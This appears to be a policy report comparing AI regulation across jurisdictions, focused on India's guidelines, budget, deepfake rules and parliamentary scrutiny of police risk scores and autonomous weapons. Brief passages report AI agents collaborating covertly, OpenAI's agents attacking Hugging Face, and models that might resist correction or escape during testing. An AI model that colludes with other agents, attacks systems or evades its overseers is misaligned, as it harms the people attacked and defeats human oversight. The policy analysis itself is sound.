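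On 12 June, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which normally stop companies from supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from the market and restored them on 1 July. While they were unavailable, in late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that, before that request, it had been unclear whether the government was singling Anthropic out.

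People who usually disagree about regulation judged the result similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress used nearly the same words in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So did an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it.

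The advantage of this approach is speed. A parliament might need four years to pass and enforce a law on advanced AI, whereas the Commerce Department took two models off the market almost at once. But a developer can't prepare for a test whose contents are secret, and outsiders can't tell whether the government acted because a model was dangerous. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions a suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic itself accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would make such a suspicion easier to test and perhaps less likely to arise.

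Export controls also suit severe risks much better than present harms. They let a government decide who may use a technology, which helps against a foreign hacker with a powerful model but does nothing for an American whose landlord uses bad screening software.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 British election after promising "binding regulation" on companies developing the most powerful AI models. In December 2025 Lord Robathan, a Conservative, asked the government how it assessed the risks of superintelligent AI. In a written answer, the government accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangers such as loss of control and AI help with chemical and biological weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

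Britain's AI Security Institute can publish findings and test models with companies' agreement, but it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and announced that it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain divided short-term from long-term harms by changing the institute's job, without a vote on a bill.

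In January 2026 the House of Lords returned to the subject in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. One Labour peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous systems that might evade human control, and urged ministers to discuss controls with other countries. A Liberal Democrat pointed out that 18 months after the election the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation. The minister replied that existing regulators, including those for data protection and medicines, already cover most AI at the point of use, and declined to speculate about future legislation.

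This is a reasonable answer about present harms, because a medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency could. It doesn't address the risk the peers had raised, because a model still in training isn't yet used in any particular sector, so no sector's regulator is responsible for it.

Another peer proposed a similar inquiry for superintelligence to the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on the ethics of human fertilisation and embryology. The government asked Warnock to lead that inquiry in 1982, it reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the resulting act in 1990. It is an encouraging precedent for settling principles early, though eight years would be a long time in AI.

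### Comparing the designs

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law or policy | Harms covered | Trigger | Enforcer | Postponed or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practices | Present harms | A listed practice | Mostly national authorities | Nothing major; bans added |
| EU: high-risk uses | Present harms | Purpose of the system | Mostly national authorities | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
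| EU: systemic risk | Mainly severe future risks | Capability; presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | AI Office | Dates unchanged |
| South Korea: high-impact uses | Present harms | Area of use | Science ministry | Fines, for at least a year |
| South Korea: safety duty | Severe future risks | $10^{26}$ operations and other conditions | Science ministry | Fines, for at least a year |
| Colorado | Unfair or mistaken decisions | Material influence on a decision | Attorney general | Duty to prevent discrimination removed; start moved to 2027 |
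| California SB 53 | Severe future risks | $10^{26}$ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney general | An earlier, stronger bill vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act | Severe future risks | Close to California's | Department of Financial Services | Ban on release removed; fines cut |
| US federal action | Severe risks, mainly cyberattacks | Unpublished | Commerce Department and others | No statute to weaken |
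| United Kingdom | Present harms under existing law | Depends on the sector | Existing regulators | Promised bill on powerful models not introduced by January |

### Almost nothing on slow social effects

None of these laws limits how many jobs a company may replace with AI or makes a company pay for retraining. The closest provisions are about information. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI on them, but this duty now starts in December 2027. Most developers of general-purpose models must document energy use. The duty to make staff competent with AI was perhaps the closest to a binding rule on skills, and the 2026 amendments softened it.

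Since 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers on its mass-layoff reporting form whether automation was a cause, a small step outside AI legislation. The answers could be useful, but they wouldn't cover a firm like the one in Bengaluru that dismisses nobody and hires 60 graduates instead of 100. In the EU, such a firm would eventually have to check the software that picked the 60, but it would have no obligations to the 40 it didn't hire.

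An AI statute may be the wrong place for such rules, since retraining and unemployment benefits can help people whether they lost their jobs to a machine or a recession. But if AI laws leave the subject out, somebody else has to raise it, and the Lords exchange shows how easily it gets dropped. A peer asked the minister what labour-market risks superintelligent AI posed, as distinct from generative AI. The minister talked about the pace of progress and then about research on capabilities that would test the limits of human control. That answer concerned a different meaning of "long-term" from the one the peer had asked about.

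### The politics of who has to comply

European lawmakers delayed the rules for AI in hiring and welfare by 16 months but kept the rules for frontier models on schedule. They gave late standards and the cost to business as their reasons for the delay, and in the same amendments they quickly banned nudification tools. The delay therefore doesn't necessarily show that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. In New York, legislators instead weakened the duties on severe risks.

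The number of businesses that must change, and how much they must change, seems to explain these outcomes better than whether a harm is near or distant. To take invented figures, if the high-risk rules cost 20,000 European firms €50,000 each and the systemic-risk rules cost ten developers €10 million each, the high-risk rules would cost €1 billion in total, ten times as much. Every member of the European Parliament would have some of those firms in their home country, while most of the ten developers would be American. In 2023, when the frontier rules stood to affect French and German developers, governments fought over those rules too.

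Nudification tools fit this explanation because they have obvious victims and very few respectable businesses depend on them. Biased hiring software has victims too, but many ordinary employers use hiring software and most of them don't think they are doing anything wrong.

The frontier AI laws that survived in California and New York also require less than the proposals that failed. A company that already has a safety plan can publish it with little extra work. Governors vetoed or negotiated away the provisions that could have blocked a product launch or exposed a developer to a large court award. The survival of these laws is therefore weak evidence that legislators care more about severe risks than about discrimination.

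Europe covered both kinds of harm in one law, but the two sets of rules didn't stay linked for long. In 2023, the dispute over powerful models nearly blocked the rules on hiring, as critics of a single bill would predict. Three years later, lawmakers delayed the hiring rules and left those for powerful models unchanged. Colorado had no second set of rules to fall back on when its legislators gave up the duty to prevent discrimination.

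A country with few frontier developers of its own might find it politically easy to impose duties on such companies, since hardly any of its voters work for them. Enforcing those duties might be harder, because a foreign developer that dislikes the rules can threaten to keep its newest model out of the country, and a small market has less bargaining power than the EU.

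## How the Indian government has framed AI harms

India has few frontier AI developers, but foreign AI companies want its hundreds of millions of internet users as customers, so it has more bargaining power than most countries in that position. Until 2026, its government mostly chose not to use that power. Ministers talked about AI mainly as a way to make India richer, and nearly all the harms they named were already happening, especially deepfakes.

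### Two weeks of compulsory permission

In April 2023, two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told the Lok Sabha, Parliament's lower house, that it was not considering a law on AI. It acknowledged concerns about bias, privacy and transparency, which are all present harms.

On 1 March 2024 the same ministry issued an advisory that looked like the start of a licensing system. Platforms were to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. They were also to prevent bias and threats to election integrity. An answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Google's Gemini chatbot had just offended ministers, and a general election was weeks away.

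People who worry about loss of control also want governments to check models before release, but they would check for dangerous capabilities, while MeitY's criterion was reliability. That criterion would have required permission for a chatbot that kept getting cricket scores wrong, but not for a reliable model that was good at breaking into power grids.

Within days a junior minister said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

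Vaishnaw then made any AI law conditional on consensus. At the Global IndiaAI Summit that July, he said all sections of society should first understand AI's threats and potential, adding, "Only then should we approach legal action" (Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*). BestMediaInfo's *Govt open to AI regulation law, says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported that he also told the Lok Sabha the government was "open to the idea" of a law if there was enough consensus. Waiting for consensus is a reasonable way to make a lasting law, but it leaves open which harm would justify one.

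### A report and a safety institute

A subcommittee of government advisers published a report on AI governance on 6 January 2025 (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation*, 2025). The subcommittee looked for gaps in existing law under four headings: deepfakes and other malicious content, cybersecurity, intellectual property, and bias. Neither unemployment nor loss of control had a heading.

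By then India had signed summit statements about severe future risks, but the government had not yet given those risks much space in its domestic documents. Perhaps officials saw the risks as a matter for the countries that build frontier models.

Later that month Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute. He has described it as "a virtual network" of institutions and contrasted it with the approach of countries that believe "a law will ensure safety" (Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*).

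*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which MeitY published that November, gives the fullest account of the institute's job. Under the guidelines, the institute should test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and train officials. It should also promote tools for reducing bias and explaining decisions, and forecast AI's effects on privacy, competition and labour. Forecasting effects on labour gives it a small role in studying slow social effects. None of these functions would let it compel a company to hand over a model, a limit it shares with Britain's institute.

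Research under the Indian government's AI safety programme so far leans towards present harms. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that the programme was supporting thirteen projects in July 2026, in areas such as reducing bias, explaining decisions, protecting privacy, detecting deepfakes and assessing risk. Risk assessment could include severe risks, but the other four areas mostly concern harms that AI already causes.

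### What 0.2% of a budget shows

The IndiaAI Mission funds those projects. The Cabinet approved the programme in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time; a crore is 10 million). One of its seven parts, Safe and Trusted AI, received ₹20.46 crore.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for building Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
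| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Administration gets five times as much of the Mission's budget as safety. The Cabinet designed the Mission mainly to fund the capacity to build and use AI, and safety was a very small part of it. The safety allocation comes to about ₹4 crore (₹40 million) a year over five years, which limits what the programme can do. If a researcher costs ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would pay for 13 or 14 people and leave nothing for computers.

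But the percentage exaggerates the neglect. Chips are expensive and researchers are comparatively cheap, so even a government that cared a great deal about safety would probably spend much more on computing. If the government doubled the computing budget and left safety funding unchanged, the safety share would fall by nearly a third. Safety researchers can also use the Mission's computers, and one percent of the computing budget would be ₹45.6 crore, more than twice the allocation for safety.

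The figure excludes other state spending, such as the budgets for police who investigate voice-clone fraud and officials who respond to cyberattacks. It is also a 2024 plan, made before the safety institute existed, rather than a record of actual spending.

The 0.2% also doesn't show that the government prioritizes present harms over future ones, because the same budget line covers both. The skills budget is 43 times larger and might help with the loss of entry-level jobs, a slow social effect, but its main purpose is to train people to build and use AI. The budget is good evidence that the government put growth ahead of every kind of safety, but very weak evidence of how it ranks the harms.

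### Six categories of risk

The ministry received more than 2,500 responses to the January report. In July 2025 it appointed a new drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, an IIT Madras professor who heads CeRAI and had sat on the earlier subcommittee. LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls the new version, published on 5 November, "a significantly changed revision".

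The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability.

The principle of "innovation over restraint" attracts the most attention, but it is weaker than its name suggests. The committee would put responsible innovation ahead of caution only when all other things are equal, so the principle doesn't apply when a regulator is deciding about a tool that might help someone black out a city.

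The six categories of risk show more clearly which harms the committee had in mind. The last column below is a judgement.

| Category in the Guidelines | The committee's examples | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, hostile inputs to critical infrastructure | Mostly present |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data that costs someone a job | Present |
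| Transparency failures | Using personal data without consent | Present |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration, geopolitical instability, changes in regulation | None of the three |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | Severe future risk |
| National security | Disinformation, cyberattacks on infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons | Present and severe |

By "systemic risks", the committee meant disruption to the supply of AI, which differs from both the European meaning and the one Bengio and colleagues use. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 interrupted supply in this way. They harmed an Indian company that had built a product on one of those models because it lost access to the model, not because of anything the model did.

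The committee had no category for job losses. It expected wide use of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and it treated education mostly as something AI could improve. It came closest to discussing slow social effects in a passage on children, where it warned that recommendation systems prioritize engagement over well-being and can harm long-term mental development.

### Loss of control, named but narrowly

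The Guidelines name loss of control as the fifth of six risk categories and give it its own subsection, which is more than most earlier Indian government documents had given it. The ten-point summary near the front lists the other five categories but leaves this one out.

The committee's remedies suit an ordinary malfunction better than an agent that resists correction. It wanted people to be able to review and override AI outputs at critical points. For high-speed share trading, where nobody could react in time, it suggested automatic circuit breakers. It also recommended monitoring, audit trails and regular tests in critical sectors. These precautions are sensible for a bank or a power station, but they would do little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, before any such institution uses it.

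Looking further ahead, the committee also warned that advanced systems "may create covert protocols or collaborate with each other", which could worsen security problems and lead to a loss of control. It recommended foresight research and simulation exercises to address this risk, but no duties for anyone who builds such agents. Eight months after the warning, OpenAI's agents collaborated in this way when they attacked Hugging Face.

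That gap follows from India's general plan to govern the uses of AI through each sector's regulator rather than govern the underlying technology. Developers of general-purpose models fall outside every sector, as they do in Britain. Of the six recommendations on mitigating risk, only the one on loss of control begins with "Require", and it applies especially to sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure.

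### Relying on laws that already existed

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. An annex matches seven harms to existing statutes: AI-made sexual images of children, impersonation by deepfake, use of personal data without consent, misleading advertisements for AI, copyright infringement, market manipulation and discrimination in hiring. All seven are present harms. The annex is only illustrative, but it is hard to think of an existing statute that the committee could have matched to loss of control or the disappearance of junior jobs.

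Existing laws cover even present harms unevenly. Cheating by impersonation through a computer has long been a crime, so the law covers the man in Kolkata who was deceived by a cloned voice, but he has difficulty finding the caller. For hiring, the annex lists laws that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of historically oppressed castes and tribes, along with a law on wages. None of these might apply to an applicant whom the software marks down for attending college in a poor district.

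The main privacy statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, was not yet in force when the committee relied on it. According to Nadkarni, it takes full effect on 13 May 2027.

The committee knew about many of the gaps and asked for an urgent review. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its definition of an "intermediary", a company that carries other people's content, covers businesses ranging from search engines to cyber cafes. Intermediaries are generally immune from liability for what their users post. The committee thought this immunity would not cover many systems that write or alter content themselves, and wanted Parliament to amend the Act to settle the matter. It also noticed that AI used to read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which Indian law forbids clinics to disclose because some parents abort girls. None of the foreign laws in the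 previous comparison mentions this danger.

For everything else, the committee preferred voluntary measures and what it called a techno-legal approach, in which software enforces the law by design. For example, a system can release a person's data only after it receives a digital token proving that the person has agreed. This approach works best where the legal duty is clear and a computer can check whether a company has met it. Consent fits that description fairly well, but it is harder to see how a software check could help graduates who can't find work.

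The committee wanted regulators to give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". "Real and present harm" favours documented injuries, but "a threat to life, livelihood or well-being" could include almost anything, from a mass attack to job losses caused by automation. Officials would probably have read the phrase narrowly, since the committee also wanted India's method of assessing risk to rest on empirical evidence of harm.

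The committee's action plan listed new laws for emerging risks under "long-term", a category with no date. In December 2025 the government repeated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that a single law across sectors was unnecessary for now.

### Deepfakes get binding rules

Deepfakes were the exception to the voluntary approach. In October 2025, at a conference run by the broadcaster NDTV, Vaishnaw promised rules against them "very soon", but said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" (NDTV (2025)). The ministry published a draft within days and the final rules in February 2026, as amendments to existing rules under the 2000 Act.

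Platforms and toolmakers now have to label realistic synthetic content and attach data that helps investigators trace it. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The draft rules required the label to cover a tenth of an image, but the final version requires only that it be prominent. Platforms have three hours to remove AI-generated content after a court or an authorised official flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The earlier limit was 36 hours.

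The ministry turned its draft into a binding duty in about four months, far faster than any of the AI statutes in Europe or the United States, because it used powers it already had. The shorter deadline should help people whose faces appear in fake videos that are spreading quickly. But it also gives platforms very little time to determine whether a video is satire or an order is lawful, and companies that risk losing their immunity have a strong incentive to delete before checking.

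These rules address a present harm, and if they work, they may also slow the loss of public trust. They do not apply to a model that finds flaws in encryption.

### The Delhi summit

The rules took effect on 20 February 2026, in the last days of the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The summit series had started at Bletchley with a focus on safety, and the new name reflected India's priorities. Delegates worked in seven groups under the headings of people, planet and progress (Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026)). One group dealt with safe and trusted AI and another with human capital, which includes work and skills. The rest covered subjects such as science, inclusion and access to computing.

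In his welcome address, Vaishnaw called for AI "for the humans, by the humans, and of the humans" and spoke of safety and dignity (Business Today, 2026). These aims are broad enough for people to support whichever AI harms worry them most. At his closing press conference, he emphasised the turnout and the investment that companies had promised (Digital Watch, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

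He also said that week that he was talking to industry and a parliamentary panel to build consensus on stricter regulation, according to exchange4media (2026). But that spring MeitY was still telling a committee of Parliament that existing laws and the new three-hour rule were enough, Singh (2026) reported in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*.

### The turn of 2026

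The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, was the first Indian authority to act on frontier models. Early in June 2026 it told banks and other firms it regulates to assess the gaps in their defences against frontier-AI cyberattacks and submit board-approved results by 30 June. Nadkarni adds that a deputy governor publicly mentioned models in the class of Mythos, the Anthropic model that later helped to break HAWK. The Reserve Bank thus used its existing powers to require work within four weeks on a severe future risk. This partly supports the view that India can manage with existing regulators, at least where they are as capable as the Reserve Bank.

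On 11 June Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law after all, because "the world of AI is very different" from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position*, pointed out that this also reversed what he had told Parliament in 2023.

The Act's age can't be the whole explanation, because the Act was nearly as old in December, when the government thought it sufficient. Two other possible causes came too late. Vaishnaw spoke on 11 June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. The Reserve Bank's alarm about Mythos fits the timing better, as does a parliamentary committee's recommendation, made that spring, to study a comprehensive law. Both are only plausible guesses.

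On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said existing law had handled the initial concerns, but "we may need to make a new law" as new threats appeared. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) gives deepfakes and labour issues as examples of those initial concerns. The mention of labour is puzzling because the Guidelines hardly discuss job losses. On 9 July Krishnan announced that the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting.

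Ten days later, Krishnan spoke about the most advanced models. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, but "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) described the aim as a framework that addresses the risks of frontier models and leaves start-ups room to innovate. Krishnan expected the framework to take some time.

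### A paper promised within a month

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that the paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework. He called safety the most important point and deepfakes a major focus. The New Indian Express reported that the paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and making sure no section of society was left behind, and that industry would have to take "primary responsibility" for the risks.

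That list combines present harms and slow social effects more fully than the Guidelines did. Its treatment of severe future risks is less clear. Cybersecurity could mean anything from stolen passwords to an attack on the power grid, and Vaishnaw described safety as "related to AI use", which may not include what a model does before anyone uses it.

Vaishnaw and Krishnan also gave different impressions of the law's purpose. Krishnan suggested in July that existing rules had already coped with deepfakes, which would make them an odd subject to put near the centre of a new law in October. One possible explanation is that deepfakes were improving quickly, as Vaishnaw said that people found them harder and harder to recognise. Another is that deepfakes are the harm voters know best, and a minister seeking consensus for a law may sensibly begin with them.

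On 23 October, at NDTV's annual conference, he said that AI's risks had "crossed a threshold" and called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). At the same conference a year earlier, he had said that passing a law was not enough. He did not specify the risks or the threshold. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he wanted human oversight of all AI systems, and shared principles for evaluating AI among the countries that lead in it. Both ideas are closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley than to concerns about fake videos. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks".

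### Waiting for the models

MeitY's consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, four weeks after the original deadline. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which placed the delay in the context of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had issued their joint statement on encryption the day before.

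A short delay is easy to defend, because a paper written in October might have treated encryption as secure and looked out of date by Christmas. But advanced models change every few months, and a ministry that waits for them to stop changing may never publish. A consultation paper is also the document in which mistakes do the least harm, because it binds nobody. It can ask how the law should deal with discoveries that officials don't yet understand.

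The delay also affects people whose problems have nothing to do with encryption. The ministry put deepfakes, skills and cybersecurity into one paper, so news about the most advanced models is now delaying all three. A woman whose neighbour has made a sexual deepfake of her can at least use the February rules, but the graduates in Bengaluru who did not find jobs have no such rules. The ministry could have published a separate paper on skills in November.

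## What India's Parliament has asked for and recommended

Members of India's Parliament could take up AI without waiting for MeitY's consultation paper, and they were questioning ministers about it by 2023. One parliamentary committee has spent more than a year on the subject, and any member can introduce a bill. None of this obliges the government to regulate AI, but it shows which harms members have in mind and has revealed some details about policing and weapons.

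### Three ways to act without a government bill

The simplest method is to ask a minister a question. Most questions get a written answer, and members can follow up on a few aloud in the chamber. The minister has to answer truthfully but doesn't have to change anything. A parliamentary committee does keep track of any promises the minister makes.

Standing committees, which are permanent and include members of both houses and several parties, can examine ministries more closely. They call in senior officials, question them for hours and ask for written replies to anything they couldn't answer on the day. A ministry may reject a committee's recommendations, but it normally has to give its reasons within three months, and the committee then publishes a report on the response.

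A private member's bill is one introduced by a member who isn't a minister. It would bind everyone if passed, but Parliament has passed only 14 such bills, the last in 1970, and most are never debated.

Private members' bills can still influence the government. In 2015 the Rajya Sabha passed a bill on transgender rights introduced by Tiruchi Siva, an opposition member. It never became law, but the government introduced its own bill the following year, and Parliament passed a later version in 2019. A bill on AI could have a similar effect, partly because it has to define the harm, name the people who must prevent it and set a penalty, whereas a member can ask a minister about "the dangers of AI" without saying what they are.

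### About a hundred questions in four weeks

The best account of what members ask comes from CeRAI, whose researchers tracked the winter session of 25 November to 20 December 2024. They searched the websites of both houses for "Artificial Intelligence", "Machine Learning" and "IndiaAI Mission", and went through the published lists of questions. They found roughly 80 to 100 questions about AI, addressed to many ministries.

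These are some of the subjects and the answers:

| Subject | Ministry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI | MeitY | An advisory group was developing a framework, and the software industry's association, Nasscom, was writing voluntary guidelines |
| Faked media and misinformation | MeitY | Existing rules already make platforms remove unlawful content |
| Privacy | MeitY | Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023 |
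| A safety institute | MeitY | The ministry had consulted industry, academics and others |
| Privacy when courts use AI | Law and Justice | A group of six High Court judges was working on data security |
| Jobs | Labour and Employment | AI may automate some routine jobs but will also create jobs |
| AI in schools | Education | About 790,000 pupils in classes 9 and 10 had chosen it as a subject |

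Ministries mostly responded to concerns about harm by naming an existing law, committee or training course. That can be a fair answer, but the data protection law was not yet in force. On jobs, the Labour Ministry pointed to an online training scheme called FutureSkills PRIME. CeRAI's account of the ministry's answer includes no estimate of how many jobs AI would remove or create.

A member of Parliament asked whether the safety institute would advise or regulate, and whether the government had decided how to choose the institute's members. MeitY replied that it had held a consultation on the institute's framework, scope and operation, but did not answer either question.

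Many of the other questions had little to do with harm. Members asked how ministries were using AI, and learned about chatbots for farmers, rainfall forecasts and a system that warns train drivers of elephants near the track.

### No record of AI-related breaches

One member asked about data breaches involving AI and the misuse of personal information. MeitY replied that the National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles India's crime statistics, had no information on them.

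Indian officials don't count voice-clone fraud separately, which complicates the argument that present harms should come first because they have documented victims. The fraud certainly has victims in India, but without a separate count, a minister can say that existing laws are adequate and nobody has the figures to show otherwise.

The gap may not be very hard to close. The Home Ministry later told a parliamentary committee that it was fine-tuning an AI model to classify complaints on the national cybercrime portal. If the model also marked complaints that mention a cloned voice or a faked video, the bureau would have a rough count. The count would miss victims who never realised AI was involved and include some who only suspected it.

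### How much the questions reveal

CeRAI concluded that members were concerned not only about deepfakes and privacy but also about AI's long-term effects on society, including the labour market and education. Its researchers wanted India's understanding of AI safety to cover both kinds of concern. By "long-term" they meant slow social effects, and their account doesn't suggest that members asked about human extinction or machines escaping control. The questions about a safety institute came closest, but the ones CeRAI describes were about the institute's powers and membership.

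The evidence that members are worried about harm is better for jobs than for education. At least one member asked directly about AI's impact on jobs. The education questions that CeRAI describes were mostly about plans to teach AI, including whether the government would make it compulsory in schools outside the central board. A member who wants more AI lessons may be worried that pupils are taught too little about AI, rather than about AI's effect on learning.

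The study covers one session, and CeRAI published no breakdown of the questions by subject or by when the harm would occur, so readers can't tell how many were about jobs. The keyword search could also miss a question about facial recognition, or about software that stops somebody's pension, if the member never used the words "artificial intelligence". Another keyword, "IndiaAI Mission", is the name of a spending programme and would tend to bring in questions about funds and computers.

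Counting several sessions in the same way would be much more informative, and would help to test the distraction claim among legislators.

The government's Governance Guidelines didn't fully adopt the broad view of safety that CeRAI's researchers recommended, even though the centre's head chaired the committee that wrote the guidelines.

### An inquiry that heard mostly from officials

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which oversees MeitY, started taking evidence on AI in January 2025. Its chair is Nishikant Dubey of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. The committee held five evidence sessions over the next year and presented its 27th report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), on 30 March 2026.

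| Session | Main witnesses |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2025 | MeitY, Nasscom, Amazon Web Services |
| 5 March 2025 | Renewable energy, financial services, revenue |
| 26 June 2025 | Home affairs, defence, power |
| 5 January 2026 | Telecommunications, tourism, culture, law, agriculture, sport |
| 27 January 2026 | Aviation, company regulation, tax, criminal investigation, personnel |

The committee heard from about 25 ministries, departments and agencies. The only witnesses from outside government came from Nasscom and Amazon's cloud-computing business. No trade union, fraud victim or independent researcher appears in the witness lists. Members therefore heard about AI's risks from people who make it or use it in government, who often know a great deal but also have programmes to defend.

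The ministries of labour and education, the obvious ones to ask about slow social effects, didn't appear at any of the five sessions. Members asked about those effects anyway. At the first session they raised job losses and employment prospects in rural India, along with bias, copyright and attacks on banks. At later sessions they asked about obscene videos made with AI and about athletes whose talent an AI scouting tool had misjudged. The minutes' summaries of members' questions, which cover the first four sessions, don't mention loss of control.

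Severe risks came up once, in Dubey's opening remarks. He listed the automation of warfare, the creation of biological weapons and irreversible changes to the human genome among AI's challenges, alongside election manipulation and cyberattacks. He also asked whether AI promotes or diminishes people's autonomy.

### Risk scores for people the police already know

The National Crime Records Bureau is developing a new version of the national system that links police stations. In the most troubling disclosure about present harms, the Home Ministry gave the committee a list of AI features planned for the new version. One would predict where crimes might happen, using past crimes, local events and other factors. Another would build a profile of a suspect from cases recorded in different states. A third would identify repeat offenders and predict "risk scores for entities", here meaning people.

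Even a fairly accurate system of this sort can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that the police score 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 will go on to commit a serious crime. If the software flags 80% of those 2,000 and only 5% of the rest, it flags 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 by mistake. About three-quarters of the people it flags weren't going to commit a serious crime.

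The scores can also reinforce themselves. If officers visit high-scoring people more often, they will record more of those people's offences, including minor ones that go unnoticed in others, and the next scores will be higher. If police have historically watched some castes or religious minorities more closely, software trained on their records will probably give members of those groups higher scores.

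The tax authorities told the committee that predictive tools would need safeguards against false alarms so that honest taxpayers aren't aggrieved. The Home Ministry's list of police features includes no comparable safeguard, though a wrong score from the police could harm someone more than a mistaken letter about a tax return.

ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) reported these plans on the day the committee presented its findings. The committee appreciated the ministry's "formidable" steps with AI and hoped for more. Its recommendations didn't mention risk scores, who could see them or how someone could challenge one. Because the system was still under development, the committee had a chance to address a harm before anyone suffered it.

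Members asked how the ministry protected privacy when it collected material from social media. The ministry answered that it used only public information, and "hence, privacy is never violated". In the same answer, it gave names and phone numbers as examples of what tools for collecting this material extract. People who post their phone number publicly for another purpose might still reasonably object to its being kept in an intelligence file.

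### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Defence Ministry listed "Lethal Autonomous weapon systems" among the fields in which significant research is under way. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. ThePrint attributed the research to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), but the ministry's list included a wider group of state-owned manufacturers, other organisations, academic institutions and start-ups. The list contained no further details of the work.

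When the committee asked about benefits and risks, the ministry said such weapons could extend the battlefield into places people can't reach and reduce casualties by keeping soldiers out of dangerous missions. It acknowledged that nobody can verify the decisions of systems based on machine learning, which are therefore "likely to result in unintended outcomes". It thought semi-automatic control, in which AI makes recommendations, could be very effective. It also said countries don't agree on what "autonomous" means, which makes it hard to set limits.

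The answer was frank, but it didn't settle whether India would ever let a weapon fire without human approval, though elsewhere in its evidence the ministry promised to maintain human oversight "in critical operations". ThePrint noted that the committee's report named no oversight body and didn't mention India's position in international negotiations on such weapons.

Autonomous weapons are hard to place among the three kinds of harm. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier causes terrible but limited harm. Thousands of drones making the same mistake could start a war, as could two countries' systems reacting to each other faster than their commanders can follow. In both cases, people hand over decisions that they can't take back in time, though this isn't loss of control in the sense of an AI system resisting its operators.

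The committee recommended that the ministry tell it the "way-out to the challenges". It didn't propose a rule that a person must approve each attack, or ask the ministry to reply by a particular date.

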